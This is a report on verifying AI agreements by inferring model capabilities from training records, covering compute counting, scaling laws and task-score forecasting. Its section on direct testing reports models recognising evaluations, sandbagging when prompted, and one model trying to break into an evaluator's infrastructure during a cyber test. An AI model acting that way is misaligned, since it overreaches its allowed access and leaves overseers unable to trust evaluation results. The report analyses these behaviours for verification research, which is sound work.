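# Inferring the capabilities of frontier AI models from their training records

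## What training records contain and why a verifier might rely on them

A training record documents how an AI model was trained. It covers how much computation went into training, the model's size, its training data, how its prediction error fell over time, and what the developer did to the model afterwards. Developers keep these records mostly to steer training and to predict how a larger model will perform. A verifier could also use them to help check compliance with an agreement that limits what AI models can do.

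If two states or two companies sign such an agreement, neither is likely to hold back for long without evidence that the other is holding back too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that verification could be crucial for this reason, since one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. The verifier, who checks compliance, may be a person, an institution or an AI system. Its most direct method would be to run the other side's model and test it, but the inspected party may refuse because a rival that can run the model might steal it. Baker and colleagues survey only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential. The verifier may also be less capable than the model, and a verifier that cannot solve a problem often cannot recognise a better solution to it or tell whether a stronger system is performing as well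 as it can.

A verifier in this position might instead try to infer capability from the training record, partly because the inputs to training are easier to check than the inside of a finished model. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, whereas outsiders could verify how much computing power was used and where the training data came from, either now or in the near future.

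### The stages of training and the contents of a record

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually general stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Loss measures how badly it predicts. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

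which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.5 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 22%, taking a geometric average.

Post-training is everything done to the model after that. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Downstream tasks are the things people want a model to do, such as answering science questions or repairing software, as distinct from predicting text. An agreement on capability would concern performance on downstream tasks rather than the model's loss.

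Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a convenient example because its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), covers most of these stages. K2's successor, Kimi K3, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The table lists the parts of a full record alongside some of the details Moonshot published for K2.

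| Part of the record | What it covers | Published for Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and design | Number and arrangement of parameters | 1.04 trillion parameters in 61 layers, with 32.6 billion active for any one token |
| Data | Amount, sources, processing | 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, some of it rephrased by a language model |
| Computation | Type of chip, running time, number of operations | Nvidia H800 chips; the number of operations follows from model size and data |
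| Recipe | Settings such as batch size (tokens per step) and learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 67 million tokens per step; constant learning rate for 10 trillion tokens, then a gradual reduction over 5.5 trillion |
| Loss curve | Loss at each step | A plot of every step, unsmoothed, with no sudden spikes |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the model | The pre-trained base model and the post-trained model |
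| Post-training | Fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks | Tool-use demonstrations built from over 3,000 real and 20,000 synthetic tools; reinforcement learning on mathematics, logic, coding and other tasks |

A full record would add the data itself, checkpoints from throughout the run and complete hardware logs. The parts of a record must also be consistent with one another. At 67 million tokens per step, training on 15.5 trillion tokens takes about 231,000 steps, so a loss curve covering half as many steps would contradict the stated amount of data.

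Forecasting from training records also depends on how complete they are. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) assembled 682 public training runs and tested how well language models and curve-fitting methods could forecast the rest of a run from its first 20%. On smooth loss curves, the strongest language models matched the best curve fitter, and information about related runs cut their error by 39%. On sparse logs, every method lost most of its forecasting skill. Forecasting a training curve is easier than forecasting what the finished model can do, so a verifier would need dense logs at least as much.

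Even a detailed record of the final run leaves out much of the work behind a model. The research group Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai in China, and found that final training runs used only a minority of each company's research and development compute. The final run's operation count leaves out the experiments that led to a better recipe. It can also leave out compute used to train other models that the new model benefits from. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot used its earlier K1.5 model and several in-house specialist models to write candidate answers for K2's fine-tuning.

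### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Existing legal thresholds for AI models rest on this quantity. For most language models a short rule gives a fair approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four more.

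Kimi K2 needs one adjustment, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 384 separate subnetworks, called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token to just 8 of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. The parameters of the other 376 do no arithmetic for that token and so add nothing to the count. N is therefore the number of active parameters:

C ≈ 6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

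Using all 1.04 trillion parameters would give almost 10²⁶, about 32 times too much. Moonshot also ran a late phase of 460 billion tokens, which would add only 3% to the total if the 15.5 trillion does not already include it. The calculation leaves out post-training, and Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately.

The inactive parameters still affect capability, because different tokens train different experts and all of them learn during the run. When Moonshot added experts in small-scale experiments while holding the number of active parameters fixed, loss fell. A model with 8 experts for each active one needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach a loss of 1.5 as a model with 48, the ratio K2 uses. Two models with the same C can therefore differ in loss, so a verifier would want both the total and active parameter counts.

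A verifier can also estimate training compute from hardware data by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs. Epoch AI's worked example is OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 chip-days on V100 chips. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A verifier with access to both kinds of data could compare the results, and a hardware total far above 6 × N × D would need explaining. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. That method is useless here because it assumes the relationship between compute and performance that the verifier wants to use.

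### The limits of direct testing

Even a verifier who is allowed to run the model can establish only a minimum level of capability by testing it. Success at repairing a piece of software proves that the model can repair it, but failure may be due to a poor prompt, missing tools or too little time to reason. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, has no obvious stopping point, and someone may find a better method after the inspection.

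Once models answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, accuracy no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts of correct answers still contain information about capability. Judging transcripts in pairs predicted a model's capability better than a baseline did, while simple features such as length did not do significantly better than the baseline. However, the method relies on a reference set of earlier models whose capabilities are known. A verifier would be most interested in a model well beyond that set, but its capabilities would also be the hardest to estimate.

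Models can also suspect that they are being tested. Some can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports signs from its pre-release testing that AI systems are losing several of the properties that allow others to monitor them. Suspicion can lower a score only by changing what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2: in 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, against 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little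 or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A verifier would need such an estimate to correct for the effect.

The worst case for a verifier is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they attempt it spontaneously. This is less reassuring for arms control than for ordinary safety testing, because a state that wants to hide a capability can supply the prompt itself or train the model to underperform on any test in the inspectors' format.

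Scores can also overstate a model's capabilities when the model cheats. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a misconfiguration. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but an inspector might reasonably hesitate to run such a model.

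A training record avoids these particular problems because a model's behavior during an inspection cannot change how many tokens it was trained on months earlier.

### Best guesses and upper limits

Most forecasts from training records estimate the most likely level of a model's capability, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether a larger model is worth its cost. A verifier instead needs an upper limit that the model is very unlikely to exceed, given its record.

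In an invented example, an agreement forbids models that would score above 70 on some measure of dangerous skill. A formula predicts a score of 60 from a model's record, and the formula's past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best guess is that the model complies, but there is a 16% chance that its true score is above 70. Among ten such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is about 82%. A verifier willing to accept a 1% risk per model would have to assume that this one might score as high as 83, and could approve only models with a predicted score below about 47, which would rule out many harmless models.

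Real conditions are probably less favourable than this. A formula fitted to ordinary models reflects how ordinary developers train them, but a party trying to evade an agreement will look for methods that yield more capability than the formula predicts. The formula would then tend to underestimate that party's models. Capability can also rise after the training record ends, if someone post-trains the model further or lets it reason for longer.

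Even the first step, estimating training compute, is uncertain for outsiders. Epoch AI gives its most secure estimates a 90% range of a factor of 3 in either direction, which would put K2 anywhere from 1 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For its least secure estimates, including GPT-4's, the factor is 31. A best guess can use the middle of the range, but an upper limit has to start from the top. A verifier with genuine logs could narrow the range a great deal, but would still face the harder problem of working out what a given amount of compute can produce. Baker and colleagues make a related point about rules, which is that proving a developer used fewer than X operations doesn't establish whether a limit of X deals with the risk.

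### From compute to capability in use

Inferring a capability from a training record usually takes several steps. Compute, together with model size and data, predicts loss. Loss predicts scores on downstream tasks, and those scores indicate what the model can do in actual use. Some methods skip loss and predict scores directly from compute, but their predictions then include the uncertainty of both of the first two steps.

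A model's design affects the loss it reaches with a given amount of compute, as in the example of K2's experts. The measured loss also depends on the text used to measure it and on how the developer divides text into tokens, so loss values from two developers are not directly comparable unless the verifier measures both models on the same text in the same units.

The amount of training data can be a poor guide to a model's scores. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Korean company SK Telecom that trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 10 trillion for its predecessor, A.X K1. The newer model scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks, which the company credits to better data processing. A verifier who ranked the two models by amount of data would have put them in the wrong order on those benchmarks. Moonshot observed a smaller effect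 under more controlled conditions. When it continued training from an early checkpoint of its own K2 model, ten passes over the same text gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while one pass over ten rephrased versions gave 28.9%.

Inferring capability in use from benchmark scores is the least secure step. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report also finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training (reproduced in *AI Safety*, 2026), which weakens any inference from pre-training alone. Public information does not let outsiders separate the effects of the two stages. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress in base models and in reasoning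 separately, but notes that too little is known about leading models to break either down further into factors such as data and training methods. A full record might make this possible, which is one reason to think a verifier could do better than outside researchers have so far.

Whether the record is true is a separate question. Every figure given here for Kimi K2 is Moonshot's own, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace external verification. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared computing was what the developer claims and confirming that there was no large undeclared computing. Authenticating a single record helps only with the first task. If a developer gave the same model another month of reinforcement learning on hidden chips, the limit inferred from the declared record could be wrong even if every entry were accurate.

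## Predicting loss from compute, model size and data

Researchers understand the step from training inputs to loss better than any later step towards capability. They train a series of small models, record the final loss of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that they can extend to larger models. Developers rely on scaling laws to decide how large a model to build, and OpenAI used one to forecast GPT-4's loss.

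A verifier with a genuine loss curve can read the final loss from it. A formula is useful when the verifier knows only the inputs, perhaps from hardware data, or when the run is unfinished or still being planned. The verifier can also use it to check a declared loss, since a value far from the formula's prediction for the declared inputs needs explaining.

### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

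L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants estimated from the runs.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it would remain however long the model trained. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training, since the model sees only a sample of text and makes a finite number of adjustments. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%.

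A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to trade size against data. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens is C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term and the data term therefore stay in a fixed proportion to each other as the budget grows. Solving for N and D gives

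N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

and putting these back into the formula gives the power law in compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With these constants the exponent is about −0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above E.

### How small differences in loss matter

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give

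L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The table compares this with a model trained with ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, and with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with the same compute budget as Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
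| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.07, or less than 4%, and raises the geometric-average probability of the correct token from 14.4% to 15.5%. The change is small because E makes up 87% of Chinchilla's predicted loss, and no amount of training reduces E.

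Differences of this size can still matter a great deal. The formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.06 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The two models also differed in some details of training, so the split between size and data may not explain the whole gap. A verifier therefore needs to know the loss very precisely. At Chinchilla's scale, a 1% error in the loss is equivalent to an error in compute of a factor of 1.7. At ten times that scale, where the curve is flatter, it is equivalent to a factor of about 2.1.

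Gopher also shows why a verifier would want to know more than the total compute. According to the formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters could match Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Chinchilla's compute. A verifier who knows only C and wants an upper limit on capability has to assume that the developer chose the best split between model size and data.

The constants are themselves uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They obtained

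L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, and the team's two other methods also gave about 20. The refit removes this inconsistency because it gives about 20 too.

With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and it would be 1.92 with ten times the compute. The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by roughly half the effect of that tenfold increase. Rounding the constants also affects the prediction. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise versions of the original constants in the paper's source files, and these give 1.92 for Chinchilla instead of 1.94, a difference equivalent to about 50% more compute.

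The two fits disagree more the further they are extrapolated beyond the data. Under the original constants, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters would reach a loss of 1.80 with about 220 times Chinchilla's compute. Under the refit, no amount of compute would be enough, because E alone is estimated at 1.82. The standard error of that estimate is 0.03, though, so 1.80 remains possible. E determines how much larger models can still improve, so this uncertainty is serious for anyone predicting their loss.

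### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

An earlier disagreement, over how to divide compute between model size and data, had larger practical consequences. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a smooth power of model size, data and compute. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50. Given ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data, whereas a developer following Hoffmann would increase both about 3.2 times.

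Several developers built models along the lines Kaplan recommended. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much data and beat Gopher on most tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs on two datasets. It reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected his team's choices one at a time.

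| Change, added to those above it | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size (constant learning rate) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

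Leaving out the last layer barely changes the operation count of a large model, but it misses most of the computation in a very small one. The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's lasted so long that small models were still in it when they should have finished training. The schedule, which Hoffmann's team had blamed, changed the exponent by only about 0.03. The result in the last row, which is again for a constant learning rate, still agrees with Hoffmann's, so Porian and colleagues concluded that lowering the learning rate is not essential to the result.

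In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started with Hoffmann's formula, left out the embedding parameters, restricted the calculation to Kaplan's range of model sizes, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also noted that Kaplan's formula for loss and compute has no equivalent of E, so its predicted loss eventually falls towards zero.

Both explanations involve choices that barely affect large models but distort the results of small ones. A verifier could not have spotted this distortion from the quality of the fit, because the reproduced Kaplan curves fit their data with R² values of 0.998 and 0.999. Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50, extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in compute, give optimal model sizes that differ by a factor of about five.

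Researchers also haven't settled on one way to fit these laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers, found that differences in the formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed for replication. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. In most of the paper's tests on held-out runs, this formula had lower errors than Hoffmann's.

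### How much tuning a scaling law needs

A scaling law describes the lowest loss that a model of each size can reach, so fitting one requires finding good training settings for every size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much searching this takes. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing the learning rate, batch size and other settings at random. They fitted a scaling law to the models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on the larger ones.

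With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the researchers still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The number of configurations mattered much more than decisions other researchers have argued over, such as how to count parameters.

This happens because good settings are rare in small models. Among the 4-million-parameter models, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, which is a fairly wide margin. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. Someone who tries four random configurations at the smaller size has a 72% chance of finding none within that margin.

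Poor tuning raises the loss of the smallest models most, which can make the curve look steeper than it is and the predicted losses for large models too low. If the tuning is equally poor at every size, the predictions will instead be too high, which is the more dangerous error for a verifier. Before relying on a developer's small runs, a verifier would want to know how many configurations the developer tried at each size.

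A thorough search takes little compute if the models are small. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A verifier with modest hardware could therefore fit a scaling law independently.

The law would still not extend very far. Lourie and colleagues fitted it several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger scales, because the estimates of E varied widely. The same problem affected a comparison of two ways of arranging a model's layers. One arrangement did better at the sizes tested, but the prediction for much larger models depended on whether the researchers assumed both had the same E. More runs reduce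 this uncertainty, but small models' losses are too far from E to provide a good estimate of it.

### What the whole loss curve adds

The laws so far predict one number, the loss at the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had already observed that the early part of a loss curve roughly predicts what happens later. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, at Meta, turned this into a formula for the whole curve. Their starting point was an earlier finding that the loss curves of small and large models nearly coincide after suitable rescaling, provided that the models share a recipe and the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If x is the fraction of the run completed, then approximately

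L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) × L₀ + Φ(x) × L_final

Here L_final is the final loss, which an ordinary scaling law predicts, and L₀ is a fitted constant. Φ(x) is the common shape of the curves, which falls to 1 at the end of the run. The formula, fitted to models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, predicted the validation loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training.

They also applied the method to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters (80 billion active). They fitted the shape of the loss curve to Microsoft's smaller models and the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, all from the first 23% of training. The predictions for the other 92 checkpoints were off by 0.34% on average, and the predicted final loss was within 0.3% of the actual value, after an extrapolation of about 130 times in compute. Under Microsoft's own scaling law, a 0.3% error in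 loss at this scale corresponds to a difference of about 13% in compute, which is precise enough to be useful to a verifier. However, the test was retrospective, and the predicted final loss came from Microsoft's published law, so the result mostly shows that the shape of the curve carries over to very large models.

For a verifier, the curve makes it possible to estimate the final loss of an unfinished run. Rearranging the formula gives

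L_final = L₀ + (L(x) − L₀)/Φ(x)

so a verifier who knows L₀ and Φ from smaller models with the same recipe could calculate the final loss from a checkpoint partway through. An agreement could then require a developer to stop before the model reaches a prohibited level. A whole curve also gives a verifier many values to compare with the declared size, data and schedule, where a final loss gives only one.

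A verifier also has to read the loss curve alongside the learning-rate schedule, because loss usually drops when the learning rate does. Kimi K2's learning rate began to fall only after 10 trillion tokens, so a verifier who judged the model by its loss at that point would have underestimated what the rest of the run could achieve. The same applies to any checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls. Lourie and colleagues routinely took such checkpoints and lowered the learning rate over an additional 25% of steps, so a developer could declare a run finished before this stage and complete it later with relatively little extra compute.

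### When the recipe is unknown

These predictions hold within one training recipe. Bu and colleagues keep the optimizer, the shape of the learning-rate schedule and the number of tokens per parameter the same across model sizes, and for mixture-of-experts models they recommend also fixing the number of experts. Changing only the ratio of tokens to parameters can make a forecast inaccurate. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), laws fitted at a single ratio predicted runs at other ratios with a mean R² of 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, while Kimi K2 used about 475 per active parameter.

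The constants do not carry over between developers either. Moonshot's small experiments had a loss of 1.5, which is below the 1.69 that Hoffmann's formula gives as the minimum for any model. The two figures are not comparable because the teams used different text and tokens.

The exponent may vary less between training recipes. In Microsoft's law for the MAI models, loss above the minimum falls as C^−0.177, and the refitted Chinchilla constants give C^−0.178. These are close for two recipes four years apart, though one match could be a coincidence. Even if the exponent were the same for every recipe, a verifier would still need the other constants to calculate a loss.

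A developer could hand over its own small runs along with the record of the large one. A verifier could then fit a scaling law to the small runs and check whether the large model's measured loss matches the prediction. If the developer had submitted small runs from an inferior recipe to look weaker, the measured loss would be lower than predicted. The verifier can't make this check without a trustworthy loss for the large model, and the law's prediction then depends on the assumption that the recipes match.

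*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss can depart far from the standard law when the training recipe changes. The team, at Q Labs, studied training with plentiful compute but scarce text. They repeated the same data many times, limited the resulting overfitting with much stronger weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small), and averaged the predictions of several models or checkpoints. Their formula keeps Hoffmann's three terms, adjusted for repeated data, and adds one for overfitting and one for averaging. On fixed data, loss kept falling as they added compute, whereas under earlier recipes it eventually rose.

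For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP, their law gives a recommended parameter count about 7,000 times that of Chinchilla's rule. This extrapolates very far, since they checked their recommended settings only up to 16 times the compute used for fitting. But a verifier relying on the older law might conclude that a developer with limited text would gain little from more chips, which would be wrong under this recipe.

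A scaling law can therefore estimate the loss well when the verifier knows the training recipe, but it cannot establish the lowest loss that a given amount of compute could reach, because an unpublished recipe might do better. At Chinchilla's scale, an undisclosed improvement that lowered the loss by 0.07 would have the same effect as using ten times the compute.

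## Predicting task scores from small training runs

A verifier who has estimated a model's loss still has to infer the model's task performance from it. Developers have the same problem when they plan a large model. They usually train small models with the same recipe, test them on a benchmark and extrapolate the scores. These forecasts miss the large model's actual score by 2 percentage points or less on some benchmarks and by 7 or more on others.

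As with loss, a verifier could predict a large model's task scores using small training runs from the developer or independent ones. The simplest versions of the method don't require running the large model.

### Model ladders

A model ladder is a series of small models of increasing size that share one recipe. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used one to predict the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The benchmarks were multiple-choice. For each question, the tester calculates the probability that the model gives to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write anything.

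The method has two steps. The first predicts a task loss, L_task, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. The formula has the same form as Hoffmann's, with separate constants for each benchmark. The second step converts the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L_task − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the distance from b to the highest possible score, L₀ is the task loss at the curve's midpoint, and k is the curve's steepness. The curve is flat at both ends because very weak models can only guess and very strong ones already have the highest possible score. To make a forecast, the researchers put the large model's parameter and token counts into the first formula, then put the resulting task loss into the second.

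The whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as the two large models. By the 6ND rule, the 13-billion-parameter model alone used about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 70 times as much as the ladder. On four benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores on these benchmarks were often noisy. Forecasts tended to be worse when the researchers used fewer ladder models.

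Many verifiers could get enough compute to train a ladder like this one. It would take about 1,700 chip-days on the V100 chips from the ImageGPT example, at 30% utilisation. A ladder with 1% of Kimi K2's compute would take about five times as many.

The harder requirement is getting task losses from small models that share the large model's recipe and data. An ordinary training record shows the loss on general text, which a verifier can't substitute for the task loss in the second formula. If the developer supplies only the large model's loss curve, the verifier can't use the method.

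### How an error in loss becomes an error in the score

An error in the first step carries over into the second, and the S-shaped curve determines how much it matters. If s is the fraction of the range a that a model has covered, the slope of the curve is

a × k × s × (1 − s)

The slope is largest at the midpoint, where s = 1/2 and it equals ak/4. On a four-option test, guessing gives 25%, so a is at most 0.75. With a steepness k of 20, the slope at the midpoint is then at most 0.75 × 20/4 = 3.75, and an error of 0.02 in the task loss moves the predicted score by up to 7.5 percentage points.

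Bhagia and colleagues fitted less steep curves, with k between 2.2 and 12.7. On their curve for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the same error of 0.02 becomes about 4.7 points. With the lowest k and a range of 0.75, it would be 0.8 points. The effect is also smaller away from the midpoint. When a model has covered a tenth of the range, the slope is 36% of its maximum.

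The curve itself may also be wrong, particularly if all the small models are near its lower end. There the formula is almost the same as

Accuracy − b ≈ (a × e^(k × L₀)) × e^(−k × L_task)

so the small models' scores reveal the product in the first bracket without revealing a and L₀ separately. Suppose that k is 10 and that every small model has a task loss of at least 1.3. A curve with a = 0.75 and L₀ = 1.00 and another with a = 0.45 and L₀ = 1.05 then differ by only about 0.1 points over the whole range of the data. At a task loss of 0.8, which a larger model might reach, the two curves are 24 points apart. A researcher can avoid this by assuming that a perfect score is possible, but the forecast then depends on the assumption, and some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions that even a perfect model would get wrong.

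### Predicting scores directly from compute

Another way to limit the accumulation of errors is to leave out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that one short formula described the scores on twelve benchmarks:

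−log Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-option test, for example, 62.5% becomes 0.5.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If Q is 0.30 at some amount of compute and 0.50 at ten times that amount, then −log Q (natural log) falls from 1.20 to 0.69. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies −log Q by 0.58, so the formula predicts that Q will be 0.67 at 100 times the original compute and 0.79 at 1,000 times.

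The team fitted the formula to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged about 2 points across the twelve benchmarks. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, which contains science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The 1.5-point error on LBPP, a programming test, was 13% of the score because the models solved few of the problems.

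In a direct comparison, the formula's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method, which Meta also used for Llama 3. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the two-step method with an S-shaped curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas, but its forecasts for larger models were worse.

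Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, that a one-step fit did worse than a two-step fit. The Apple comparison covered a modest increase in compute with 20 tokens per parameter throughout, whereas Bhagia's team forecast the scores of models trained on about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, far more than a typical small run. Compute alone predicts scores less well when that ratio varies. No experiment has tested whether this explains the disagreement, so a verifier would do well to run both methods and treat a large gap between their predictions as a warning.

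Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included those with the most tokens per parameter. None of their formulas works for a task that small models cannot do at all. They excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores disturbed the fit. They also found that extrapolation was reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task.

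### Learning from the histories of many runs

The methods described so far use a fixed formula and a few numbers from each run. A training record can contain much more, including test scores at each checkpoint and the model's probability for every token in a validation text. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores from this fuller history. Averaging the token probabilities into one loss discards information, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

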